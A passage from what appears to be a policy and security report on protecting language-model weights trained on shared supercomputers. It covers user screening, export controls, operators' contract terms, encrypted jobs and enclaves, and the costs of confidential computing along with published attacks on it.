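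Some checks are technical. In March 2022 CSC blocked connections from Russian and Belarusian networks, whatever the user's nationality, and it has since strengthened its network monitoring to block logins from sanctioned countries. A Finnish researcher therefore cannot log in from Moscow, but a Russian citizen employed in Helsinki can apparently log in from Helsinki unless they are under sanctions. Nationality may still matter in some cases, because LUMI allows software and hardware makers and funders to set limits based on it.

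Sweden, a member of the LUMI consortium, has stricter location rules for its own national services. NAISS (2026), the Swedish allocator, permits access only while the user is in the EU or certain other countries, including Japan, Switzerland and the United States, so a team member attending a conference in Brazil would have no access while there. NAISS says its restrictions typically depend on actions, affiliation and location "rather than citizenship", and it reserves the right to screen users.

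NAISS also bars users from transferring model weights to countries or organisations under export restrictions, including through cloud storage and shared repositories. It does not explain how a team can follow this rule and still publish a model for anyone to download.

| | Fugaku | ABCI | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers in Japan and abroad | Residents of Japan, as a rule | Organisations in the EU and associated countries, for EuroHPC's share |
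| Role of nationality | RIKEN records it | Affects who counts as a resident | No general restriction, but suppliers and funders may set one |
| Foreign ties | Specific categories | Specific categories | Sanctioned people, and organisations operating in sanctioned countries |
| Military ties | User, family, employer, collaborators | Employer and funders, for people under review | None mentioned |
| Who checks individuals | RIKEN | AIST, after the user's declaration | The user and the project's leader |
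| Source | RIKEN | ABCI, AIST | LUMI, EuroHPC JU |

### American rules on remote users

LUMI's contracts with American suppliers also require it to prevent uses that breach US export controls. For years those controls hardly applied to remote users. In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, decided that they did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

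BIS narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to organisations headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers organisations whose ultimate parent company is based there. A data centre that starts supplying any of these organisations after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

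Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That many GPUs are enough for a serious training run, since the largest run for Spain's models sometimes used only 512. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

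The rule probably affects few academic projects, because a European or Japanese centre would rarely lend that many GPUs to a Chinese organisation. It depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it does not bar a Chinese citizen employed by a Finnish university. BIS treats subsidiaries more strictly than Japan does. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the existing licence requirement for chips depends on where a company is headquartered, even when the subsidiary receiving them is elsewhere.

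Licences to sell chips to China itself carry more direct conditions. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some of these sales case by case, but only with safeguards that include checks on customers and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Those conditions do not apply to chips delivered to Finland or Japan.

The November rule also abolished an export category that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced.

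### What screening can stop

Screening works best against someone who applies openly and has a disqualifying tie, such as a job at a sanctioned institute. It is much weaker against someone secretly working for a foreign government, who can give false answers. Category 3 depends almost entirely on people admitting that they take instructions. A false declaration still gives the centre grounds to cancel the account, and the threat of prosecution may deter some people.

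A thief with a stolen account faces no screening, because the centre has already approved the account's owner. Blocking foreign networks is only a small obstacle, because the intruders of May 2020 logged in through hijacked computers in other countries, and a thief is unlikely to obey a rule against disguising their location. The Fugaku intruders did not need a user account.

None of the intrusions at research centres described so far is known to have started with a legitimate user who meant harm. The closest case involved customers of Pulsed Media, a commercial company. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such users are rare, because a researcher who copies their own project's checkpoints looks like any other user.

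Screening the thousands of users outside a model's team matters only if one of them can get past the file permissions. The kernel flaws of 2026 made that a realistic danger, so screening has some value. That value is hard to judge because there seem to be no public figures on how many applicants centres reject or why. Keeping the list of project members short and current probably protects an unreleased model more than checking everyone else's nationality.

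### The records as a target

RIKEN's records would interest a foreign intelligence service because they could show which researchers receive foreign money and whose relatives serve in the armed forces. The service might use these details to choose whom to approach or put under pressure. A theft would be hard to remedy, because users can replace a stolen key in minutes but cannot change their family or work history. Intruders reached part of Fugaku's registration data in November 2026, so RIKEN has to treat this danger as real.

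RIKEN may also share the data with maintenance contractors and with the organisation that promotes Fugaku's use. They have to follow RIKEN's rules, but each extra copy also has to be protected. RIKEN promises to delete personal information promptly once it no longer needs it, but sets no fixed period.

LUMI needs fewer such details because it relies on declarations and on identity checks by home universities, but this means project leaders have to compare colleagues' names with sanctions lists, which few researchers are trained to do. A centre that must ask for more could store only the result of its review in the account system and keep the answers and identity documents offline, or delete them once the law allows.

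### Discrimination and lost talent

Critics can object that screening treats foreign researchers as suspects. Defenders can reply that Japan's legal tests concern residence, employment and funding, and that Japanese citizens can fail them too. Some centres still require more of foreign applicants. The Institute of Science Tokyo (2024) tells all non-Japanese applicants except permanent residents to consult its export-control staff before applying for an account on its TSUBAME machine. A foreign professor who has worked in Tokyo for years but lacks permanent residence therefore has to take a step that a Japanese colleague usually does not. ABCI may treat a foreign student as a non-resident, even after six months in Japan, if the student plans to spend the summer at home.

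Even a review that ends in approval can cause a delay, which matters when a grant of computing time has an end date. A newly arrived student without a job in Japan would remain a non-resident for longer than the about five months it took to pre-train Apertus.

Access rules can also keep collaborators out for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In HANAMI, a joint research project between Europe and Japan, scientists who wanted to use Fugaku could not if their institutions had no agreement with RIKEN. A consortium as large as OpenEuroLLM would have trouble under such terms. EuroHPC JU and RIKEN signed a letter of intent in June 2025 to widen access, according to RIKEN (2025).

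Centres must follow export-control law, but they have some choice in how they apply it. Rules based on affiliation and location, like Sweden's, treat two colleagues in the same office alike whatever their passports, and there is little sign that such rules protect a machine less well than rules that require recording everyone's nationality. Teams can reduce the burden of checks by giving accounts only to the people who run the training, while other members prepare data or test released versions elsewhere. Limiting accounts does not remove every legal duty, however. In Japan, sharing controlled technology with a non-resident colleague can need permission even if that colleague never logs in.

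## Companies training models on LUMI, Leonardo and ABCI

Companies that pass these checks can train on public machines too, and the access rules usually let them keep their models private. The rules give companies much less protection if someone steals a model. AIST Solutions, which operates ABCI for AIST, accepts liability for an incident only if it caused the incident deliberately.

### Tilde, Silo AI, Almawave and Preferred Networks

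Tilde won its 2 million GPU hours on LUMI in a European Commission competition. The Commission expected winners to release their models, at least for non-commercial use, or to publish their findings. Tilde published its model's weights under a licence that also allows commercial use. According to LUMI, the company now plans to adapt the model to specific business uses, and it could keep those versions private. Its chief executive, Artūrs Vasiļevskis, said this work would need "powerful and trustworthy infrastructure like LUMI", so Tilde may also develop its most commercially valuable versions on the shared machine.

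Silo AI, a Finnish company that the chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, worked with University of Turku researchers to train its first Poro model on 512 of LUMI's two-chip GPUs. It published checkpoints during training, so a thief would have gained very little by stealing the model. The finished model's licence permits almost any use. The later Poro 2 70B builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, so its users must also follow Meta's licence conditions.

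The Italian company Almawave trained the Velvet family of models on Leonardo and released them in January 2025. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, trained PLaMo-13B on ABCI and released it in 2023. Both companies chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets even competitors build products on the weights.

Stealing any of these models would have given someone at most a head start. Syncable, a Danish startup, has more to lose because its models are part of the product it sells. They are small language models that read a customer's software code and generate the set-up needed to run it. LUMI reports that Syncable has moved their training from commercial clouds to LUMI and mentions no plan to release them. Someone who altered the weights could also harm Syncable's customers, because the models write settings for networks and access control.

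### Free computing time in Europe

EuroHPC JU has a separate industrial route for companies, which can take up to 30% of its share of computing time, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes three sizes of grant:

- Playground gives beginners a small amount of computing time within two working days.
- Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval within four working days.
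- Large Scale is for anything bigger, and evaluators assess the applications after regular cut-off dates.

Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing for any of the three, while other industrial users can buy time. Fast Lane's maximum allocation is a fortieth of Tilde's grant, so it suits companies adapting an existing model. The quick approvals help startups but leave little time to find out who is behind a new company.

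A company can also take part in a publicly funded research project. EuroHPC JU originally aimed its call for AI and data-intensive work at industry, startups and public bodies (EuroHPC JU, 2025). By June 2026 it offered this call to collaborative projects, with a fixed 12-month allocation and a one-month peer review (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Projects that need an extremely large allocation go through a separate six-month review.

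EuroHPC JU explains that users who receive free computing time generally commit to acknowledging the machine in their publications, contributing to events that publicise the work, and submitting a final report. None of these commitments obliges a company to publish its model's weights, although an individual call can add conditions, as the Commission's competition did. But a company that wants to hide the existence of a model should probably train it elsewhere, because it has to describe its project to get the time and report on it afterwards.

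These commitments all bind the user. The company has to check the conditions of the particular call and the terms of the centre that runs the machine for provisions on liability, confidentiality and audits. Under LUMI's terms, users have to judge its security for themselves. A company that receives free computing time also has little bargaining power to ask for better terms.

### Paid use of ABCI

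Companies normally buy time on ABCI by paying AIST Solutions in advance for points, which their jobs use up. Other Japanese centres also sell time to companies that want to keep their results private. The University of Tokyo's *Wisteria/BDEC-01 スーパーコンピュータシステム 利用負担金表* (2025), a price list for one of its supercomputers, has separate categories for companies that publish their results and companies that do not. In June 2026 RIST, a foundation that promotes the use of HPCI's machines, opened a paid scheme for certain government-funded projects. Users can start within a week and do not have to publish.

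The 29 November 2024 version of ABCI's terms for companies is unusually detailed. Some clauses may have changed in the revised version that took effect on 23 March 2026 (ABCI, 2026).

Under the 2024 terms, a company owns the intellectual property it creates on ABCI unless staff of AIST or AIST Solutions contributed to the work or the parties have agreed otherwise. The company has to acknowledge ABCI in research papers and inform AIST Solutions before announcing in a press release or at a conference that it used the machine. It does not have to publish anything, and it can normally leave trade secrets out of its application.

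AIST Solutions promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures against leaks and loss of users' data. Its staff may not look at the data or pass it to others without the customer's explicit consent, with two exceptions. AIST Solutions may disclose data to AIST or to contractors if operating the service requires it, and the recipients must follow the same rules. It may also obey a court or government order, but it must tell the customer.

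Model weights are not "confidential information" under these terms. That category covers information that one party gives the other and marks as secret, and it excludes data stored on the machine. The duty to protect confidential information lasts for five years after the contract ends. The terms list AIST Solutions' exemption from liability among the clauses that also continue, but not the clause on users' data.

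An annual contract ends on 30 March, and AIST Solutions deletes the customer's files at the end of September. The weights may therefore remain on ABCI's disks for six months after the contract ends, and it is unclear whether the promise to protect them still applies during that time. A court might well decide that it applies until the files are deleted. A company can avoid the question by deleting the files itself before the contract ends.

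ABCI's liability clause favours the operator, AIST Solutions, which pays no compensation for accidents or incidents connected with the use of ABCI, for breakdowns, or for lost data, unless it deliberately caused the incident. Where it is liable, it covers only direct and ordinary losses, not lost profits, which would probably be the largest part of the damage from a stolen model. A Japanese court might refuse to apply such a broad exemption to gross negligence, but a company would have to sue to establish this. Customers must pay for damage they cause by breaking the rules, including claims from third parties.

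If ABCI closed as Fugaku did, customers would also bear the cost, because AIST Solutions does not refund fees when it suspends the service. Ordinary customers can carry unused points into the next financial year only if ABCI is down for more than 20 days and is still closed on 30 March.

### Audits and an operator's record

A customer cannot easily check how well AIST Solutions keeps its promises. According to ABCI's security white paper, which AIST last updated in June 2023 for the previous version of the machine, AIST forbade customers to test the system for vulnerabilities. Customers could tour the building but not inspect its physical security. AIST kept logs for at least a year but in principle did not show them to customers. After an intrusion, a company might therefore be unable to find out for itself whether anyone had opened its checkpoints.

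AIST arranged an external audit about once a year, limited administrators' powers, and checked their changes against the work they had announced. It would inform users of an incident "as necessary", which left the decision to AIST. It also warned that the risks of having many customers on one machine were difficult to avoid completely. By default, groups could not access each other's data, but a group's members could change this for their own data, so a company depended on its own staff to keep file permissions strict.

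A company considering ABCI would also look at the security record of its operator, AIST. In 2018, AIST reported that attackers had gone undetected in its office systems for more than three months and may have seen 120 items of unpublished research and about 200 items relating to joint-research contracts. The intrusion happened before ABCI was fully operational, and AIST was candid about the causes, but a company should still ask whether AIST keeps ABCI separate from those office systems.

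### Compared with a commercial cloud

Large cloud providers also limit their liability. Their standard contracts usually cap it at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. A company that spent 2 million euros training a model worth 50 million would therefore recover only a small part of its loss from either a cloud provider or a public centre.

The cloud's advantage is more in preventing breaches and giving customers evidence of security. Google Cloud's *Google Security Overview* (2024) lists encryption of stored data among its main security controls. Large providers also generally let customers manage their own encryption keys, see who has opened their files, and test their own set-ups for weaknesses. They rarely let an ordinary customer inspect a data centre, but they provide independent audit reports and usually promise by contract to notify customers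 of a breach.

| | EuroHPC's free access | ABCI, 2023 and 2024 documents | Large commercial cloud, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free for small AI companies | Prepaid points, no refunds | By use or long-term commitment |
| What the user must disclose | Acknowledgement, publicity events, final report | Acknowledgement in papers, notice before publicity | Nothing about results |
| Compensation for a stolen model | Depends on call and centre | None, unless the operator acted deliberately | Capped, often at a year's fees |
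| Evidence for the customer | Depends on call and centre | External audit about yearly, no access to logs | Auditors' reports, access logs |
| Notice of a breach | Depends on call and centre | "As necessary" | Promised in the contract |
| Source | EuroHPC JU | ABCI | – |

Smaller commercial providers may offer less. Preferred Networks, which once trained on ABCI, is now a partner in Preferred Computing Infrastructure, a company that rents out computing power. Under its terms of service, *Preferred Computing Platform サービス利用規約*, Preferred Computing Infrastructure can change the terms at its own discretion if it informs customers first. AIST Solutions can also change its terms during a contract, with 30 days' notice.

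A company on ABCI can insist on ownership of its model, the consent rule for staff and notice of court orders, because the standard terms include them. It can also apply to reserve part of the machine, for several years if it wishes. A reservation keeps other customers' jobs off the company's GPUs but does not by itself provide separate storage. For that, the company may need a secure partition of the kind some centres offer for sensitive data.

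### Price, scale and sovereignty

Price is the clearest reason to accept weaker terms. Even at one euro per GPU hour, Tilde's grant would have been worth 2 million euros. Lishuai Jing, a co-founder of Syncable, said extensive experiments on commercial clouds would have used up the company's budget and taken weeks. ENCCS's *42labs accesses MareNostrum 5 to develop a Swedish LLM* describes how a consultancy used dozens of NVIDIA H100 GPUs at no cost to adapt a small Llama model to Swedish. The consultancy hopes to release the weights of a larger version, so it has little to lose by training on a shared machine.

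AIST Solutions offers developers of advanced models a 15% discount on ABCI if they reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days, according to ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026). Each node then costs 229.5 points a day, so the smallest reservation comes to 660,960 points. At ABCI's 2024 financial year price of 220 yen a point, which may have changed since, this would be about 145 million yen (0.9 million dollars). Each node has eight GPUs, so the cost would be about 263 yen (1.65 dollars) per GPU hour.

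ABCI is also large enough for serious training. It has 6,128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024, *ABCI 3.0*), so the smallest reservation under the programme takes about 4% of the machine.

Such capacity is not always available. In 2025, ABCI stopped selling points for the rest of the financial year because demand threatened to exceed the available computing time (ABCI, 2025). It ended sales again on 30 October (ABCI, 2026). A company that has to repeat weeks of training after an intrusion may therefore be unable to buy the extra time until April.

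Sovereignty matters most to companies whose customers are governments. American courts can order American cloud providers to hand over data stored abroad, whereas a public centre in Finland or Japan is subject to that country's law. Vasiļevskis argued that Europe cannot depend on models built outside its borders, and a company that says this would find it awkward to train its own models on an American cloud. The public machines still depend on American GPUs.

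Japan's government has meanwhile steered some developers towards commercial providers, whose computing time it also subsidises. In the 2026 round of GENIAC, its subsidy programme for foundation models, the economy ministry (METI) barred applicants from buying computing time from public research institutes and national universities. AIST is a public research institute, but a company sells ABCI's time, so it is unclear whether the rule covers ABCI.

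### Safeguards a company can add itself

A company can make old checkpoints useless to a thief without changing anything at the centre. It creates a pair of encryption keys on its own premises and copies only the public key to the supercomputer. After writing each new checkpoint, the training job encrypts the previous one with this key and deletes the unencrypted copy. Decrypting the checkpoint requires the private key, which stays on the company's premises.

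An intruder who arrives six months into the run then finds one readable checkpoint instead of dozens. The encryption takes little computing time, because a single modern processor core can encrypt more than a gigabyte a second and many cores can share the work. However, if the newest checkpoint is damaged, the company has to decrypt an older one on its own computers and upload it again. An intruder with root access can also still copy the newest checkpoint or wait for the next one.

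Moving checkpoints off the supercomputer quickly and deleting the originals gives thieves less time to steal them there. It also gives the company a backup, which neither LUMI nor ABCI provides. The company's own server should fetch the files, so that the supercomputer never stores a login for that server.

Keeping the final training stage in-house probably gives a company the most protection for its money. Pre-training needs thousands of GPUs, but fine-tuning the model for a particular task often needs a few dozen or fewer. If the company does this work on its own computers, the final weights and its customers' data stay off the shared disks. It still has to check that nobody altered the base model before it left the supercomputer.

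A thief could steal the base model and train it further, but this hardly matters for a company like Tilde, which has already published its base model. Its secrets would be the versions it adapts for customers, and the jobs that train them are small enough to run outside the shared supercomputer.

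## Enclaves for sensitive data and confidential computing

An intruder with root access to a node may be able to read the weights a training job is using, even if old checkpoints are encrypted. Hospitals and statistics offices have the same problem with personal records, and some centres have built protected services for them on shared supercomputers. One method keeps each job encrypted until it reaches a guarded node. Another turns part of the machine into an enclave with its own accounts, storage and network rules. Confidential computing uses processor features to encrypt a job's memory and is meant to stop even the machine's administrators from reading it.

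### Encrypted jobs in Göttingen

GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, processes medical data on a cluster that it shares among many researchers. GWDG's *Secure HPC* describes the procedure:

1. The researcher prepares the job on a "secure client", a Linux computer that must itself be safe because it handles the data unencrypted. Most public cloud machines do not qualify.
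2. The client encrypts the data, the software and the job script. The data go into a LUKS container, a file that Linux can open as an encrypted disk.
3. The client deposits the keys in Vault, a key server, and uploads the encrypted files to the shared file system.
4. The client logs in over SSH, signs the job and submits it to Slurm, which cannot read the script.
5. An isolated compute node proves its identity to Vault with its own private key, fetches the keys and runs the job.

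Besides an ordinary account, users need a token for Vault, which they get by contacting the staff, according to GWDG's *Getting Started*.

In this system, a thief who has copied only a researcher's SSH key can download the encrypted files but cannot decrypt them or sign jobs, whereas a thief who controls the secure client can do all three.

GWDG (2023) promised in slides on the system that "even legitimate admins" would not get access to the data. This is plausible for the people who run the file system, the login nodes and the scheduler. But somebody has to maintain the guarded nodes, and anyone who can change the software on them could presumably read a job's memory or copy the node's private key.

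The University of Münster has a simpler method with a weaker security guarantee. Users pass their password to the job through MUNGE, Slurm's authentication program. The university's *Data Encryption* warns that administrators know the secret MUNGE relies on and can therefore recover the password.

CSC and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also developed *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured*, a set of tools for running encrypted jobs on a supercomputer, again with Vault as the key server. The tools do not seem to have become a service on LUMI, since Kielipankki found no additional security features there in June 2026.

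### FRIDGE on Isambard-AI and Dawn

Britain's FRIDGE project starts from trusted research environments, locked-down systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data. These environments rarely have enough GPUs to train large models. *FRIDGE* (Madge, 2025) points out that supercomputers have the GPUs but few controls on data entering and leaving. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol, which host the national AI machines Dawn and Isambard-AI.

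NVIDIA and other manufacturers try to solve the problem in hardware, but FRIDGE relies on separation and contracts. In *FRIDGE*, O’Reilly (2026) explains how the project extends an existing trusted environment onto a supercomputer. Bristol or Cambridge isolates a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the Turing Institute or King's College London, which configures them as part of its own environment. An encrypted tunnel connects the two parts, which can communicate only with each other.

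Researchers enter the enclave through the trusted environment, not the supercomputer's public login nodes, so a stolen SSH key for Isambard-AI would not give an attacker access to it. The FRIDGE project's *FRIDGE GOV* requires the lead researcher to get the project approved and each participant to complete training before researchers get access.

The project is testing this on three collections of health data, including UK Biobank, which follows 500,000 people. In February 2026, O'Reilly still listed several unsolved problems, such as keeping one shared copy of each dataset up to date and serving hundreds of projects.

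O'Reilly acknowledges the main weakness, which is that only a legal agreement stops the supercomputer's host from looking inside the enclave. An intruder who has taken over the host's management network could also look inside, and isn't bound by that agreement.

The Dutch centre SURF had earlier created enclaves without setting aside part of a machine. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes virtual clusters that run under Slurm on an existing supercomputer. These clusters are more flexible than a fixed partition, but ordinary virtual machines do not hide their memory from the host either.

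### Checking what leaves

In a trusted research environment, staff normally check results before a researcher may take them out. They can inspect a table of averages fairly easily, but not a trained model. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* warns that models are more likely than classical statistics to encode personal data that someone could later extract. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, held workshops with researchers, data owners and the public to develop a way of assessing that risk before release.

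A team training a national model would use the same check for a different purpose, to keep the weights inside the enclave until the release date. This is easier, because the reviewer does not need to understand the model. During the run, only small files such as error curves and short logs have to leave the enclave. If it let out 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need almost ten years to remove the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, even after compressing them to 35 gigabytes. On an ordinary supercomputer, someone with a team member's login can copy the uncompressed weights in under half an hour.

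The limit would also apply to the team's own backups, which would need a separate, approved route to one fixed destination. The team would have to guard that destination as carefully as the enclave. GWDG's published procedure does not include a review of exports, so an authorised user, or a thief who has taken over the secure client, can retrieve and decrypt whatever the job produced.

### A run on thousands of GPUs

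GWDG's *Use Cases & Requirements* recommends the service for deep learning on medical data but not for interactive work. Ruling out interactive work would hardly affect a large training run, which is a chain of unattended jobs. The number of nodes is a bigger obstacle. A run the size of Apertus's, on 4,096 GPUs, would need 1,024 guarded nodes, each with its own key. All of them may write parts of the same checkpoint, but only one node at a time can safely write to an ordinary LUKS container, so the team would need many containers or another way of encrypting its files.

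An enclave like FRIDGE's would suit a long run better in one respect, because the centre could set up the boundary once and leave it for months. But Isambard-AI has about 5,400 GPUs, so a run on 4,096 would take three quarters of the machine from other users. It would also be harder to shrink a run when others need the machine, as happened on MareNostrum 5, because staff would have to wipe the released nodes and change the network rules each time.

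Neither GWDG nor the FRIDGE project has reported a run of this size. The methods seem more practical for fine-tuning.

### Encrypted memory and remote attestation

TRUSTEE, a follow-on project to FRIDGE, is exploring how researchers could use computers whose owners they do not trust. DARE UK's *TRUSTEE* contrasts this with FRIDGE, in which the host and the trusted environment share responsibility. The project aims to use confidential computing, which would stop the host from seeing the data even if it failed to meet its responsibilities.

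The host's operating system can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to GPUs by encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU and blocking the host from reading the GPU's memory.

The user still has to check that the machine is in this mode, since an administrator could set up an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it is protected. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how remote attestation provides this check. Each GPU contains a private signing key that NVIDIA builds in at the factory and no software can read. When the virtual machine starts, the GPU and the processor produce signed reports on their state. A verification service compares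 these reports with known good values, and the virtual machine receives the keys to the model only if they match.

A team could keep its training dataset and latest checkpoint encrypted on the shared file system and use a server on its own premises to release the key. The job would also have to encrypt each new checkpoint before writing it, because confidential computing protects data in memory but not files. Like a container's signature, attestation shows which software started, but not whether it is harmless.

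Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's own part of the system because it contains proprietary components and undocumented functions (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

### What it costs in speed

Most published measurements are of inference, the use of a finished model, because companies want to offer private chatbots. The table lists them separately from measurements of training.

| Workload | Hardware | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
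|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, adapted software | 1 NVIDIA B200 | Typically about 1% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, repeatedly loading different models | 1 NVIDIA H100 | 31–41% less output | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Inference, adapted software | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% or about 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
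| Inference, adapted software | NVIDIA B300 server | 1–7.5% less output | NVIDIA |
| Training, 41 billion parameters | 8 B200s | Each step takes 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, smaller models | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | Each step takes 8.7 times as long on average | Lee and colleagues |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much confidential computing slows GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures, but they ran each test on the same server with the protection on and off. With a single GPU, the slowdown comes mainly from commands and small transfers, as each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Software that bundles commands and moves results in the background removes nearly all of this slowdown. *Performance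 of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger slowdown because its test kept loading new models through the slow encrypted link.

During training, GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and the B200 encrypts this traffic too. Better software cannot remove the resulting slowdown. The 13% in the table is for bf16, a common 16-bit number format. With the faster 8-bit format FP8, each step took 24% longer. Training Apertus took more than 6 million GPU hours, and a 13% slowdown would have added roughly 800,000.

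*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the much worse result. NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers for several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the protection with their own encryption programs. One language model, GPT-2-XL, took over 41 times as long per step. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to three times as long. The later measurements on real hardware suggest that the imitation greatly overstates the slowdown inside one server.

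None of these researchers measured training across many servers, which a national model needs. Supercomputers normally move data straight from a GPU to the network, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through the CPU on both the sending and receiving servers, over a link that Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

By a rough calculation, a model with 70 billion parameters produces 140 gigabytes of gradients, the corrections that GPUs must combine at each step. If every server of eight GPUs holds one copy of the model, each GPU sends about 35 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.7 seconds on a 400-gigabit network connection but at least 3.5 seconds over the encrypted link. For comparison, a whole step of the Apertus run took just under six seconds. Part of the exchange can happen during other calculations, and spreading the model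 over more GPUs reduces the data each one sends, but the slowdown would probably still be well above 13%.

### Hardware in the five machines

NVIDIA supports confidential mode across several GPUs only on certain hardware combinations. For the Hopper generation, it requires a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and a recent AMD or Intel processor. Traffic between the GPUs is faster in this mode because it is not encrypted. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a guide to running protected containers, adds that all GPUs in a server must belong to the same protected virtual machine. This requirement suits training jobs that use a whole node but not small jobs that share one.

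| Machine | Main training hardware | Could it run confidential training? |
|---|---|---|
| LUMI | AMD EPYC processors, AMD MI250X GPUs | No, the GPUs have no such mode |
| MareNostrum 5 | Fourth-generation Intel Xeon, four H100s per node | Not in a combination NVIDIA lists |
| JUPITER | NVIDIA Grace processors with Hopper GPUs | No, the processor lacks the feature |
| Alps | NVIDIA Grace processors with Hopper GPUs | No, the processor lacks the feature |
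| ABCI 3.0 | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, eight H200s per node | Yes on paper, within one node |

The Grace processor does not support CCA, the confidential computing standard from the chip designer Arm. NVIDIA fixed the processor's design before Arm had fully settled the standard, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*). Isambard-AI has the same processors, so TRUSTEE's approach would need other hardware there.

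None of the five centres is known to offer confidential computing for training. To offer it, even ABCI would have to change its servers' settings, run protected jobs in virtual machines and accept slower traffic between nodes. Centres are more likely to get it when they replace their machines. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system protects 72 GPUs as one unit. A large run needs far more GPUs than that, so the system's usefulness will depend on the connections between units. An emerging standard called TDISP could let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

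### Attacks on the protections

Confidential computing depends on secrets inside the processor, and researchers have repeatedly extracted some of them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed one such attack in October 2025 and summarise it in *TEE.fail* (2026). They placed a home-made circuit board between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. Identical data at the same address always produced identical encrypted data, which let them work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars, though the attacker also needed control of the server's operating system.

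One of the stolen keys was an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. The researchers could use it to make an unprotected computer appear protected. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

This matters even at a well-guarded centre, because someone could extract an attestation key from a server they own and use it after breaking into the supercomputer over the network. The team would then see a valid attestation and send its decryption key to a machine the intruder can read. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in a secure place. A supercomputing centre could easily give its users a list of its processors, because they rarely change.

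AMD and Intel do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Both companies had in effect warned customers that they must trust anyone with access to the building. The Hacker News describes a later attack, DDRop, that needed only brief access and a board costing under 200 dollars to defeat protections from both makers.

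Whether an attack requires physical access is sometimes disputed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys, and called their attack "software-only". In August, AMD thanked Shen in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) for reporting a flaw that AMD said requires physical access. AMD had issued fixes anyway, starting in November 2025. If both documents concern the same flaw, which seems likely, AMD disagrees with Shen and Qin about whether an administrator could exploit it remotely.

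Other attacks need only control of the host, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one that used malicious motherboard firmware to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. With *TDXRay* (2026), a compromised operator can observe which parts of memory a program protected by Intel TDX uses. Intel responded in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance. Access patterns probably reveal more about the text a model processes than about its weights, because training reads all the weights in much the same order whatever their values.

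### Which threats each method removes

| Threat | Encrypted jobs, as at GWDG | Enclave, as in FRIDGE | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users of the machine | Removed, if the nodes are well isolated | Removed, if the boundary holds | Removed, even if they gain root access to the host, barring hardware flaws |
| Stolen account of a team member | Removed if the thief has only the SSH key | Reduced by separate login and export checks | Not removed |
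| Administrators, or an intruder with their powers | Reduced, but not for those who control the guarded nodes | Forbidden by contract only | Largely removed, barring hardware flaws |
| Someone with physical access | Stolen disks are unreadable, running nodes are not protected | Not removed | Not reliably removed |

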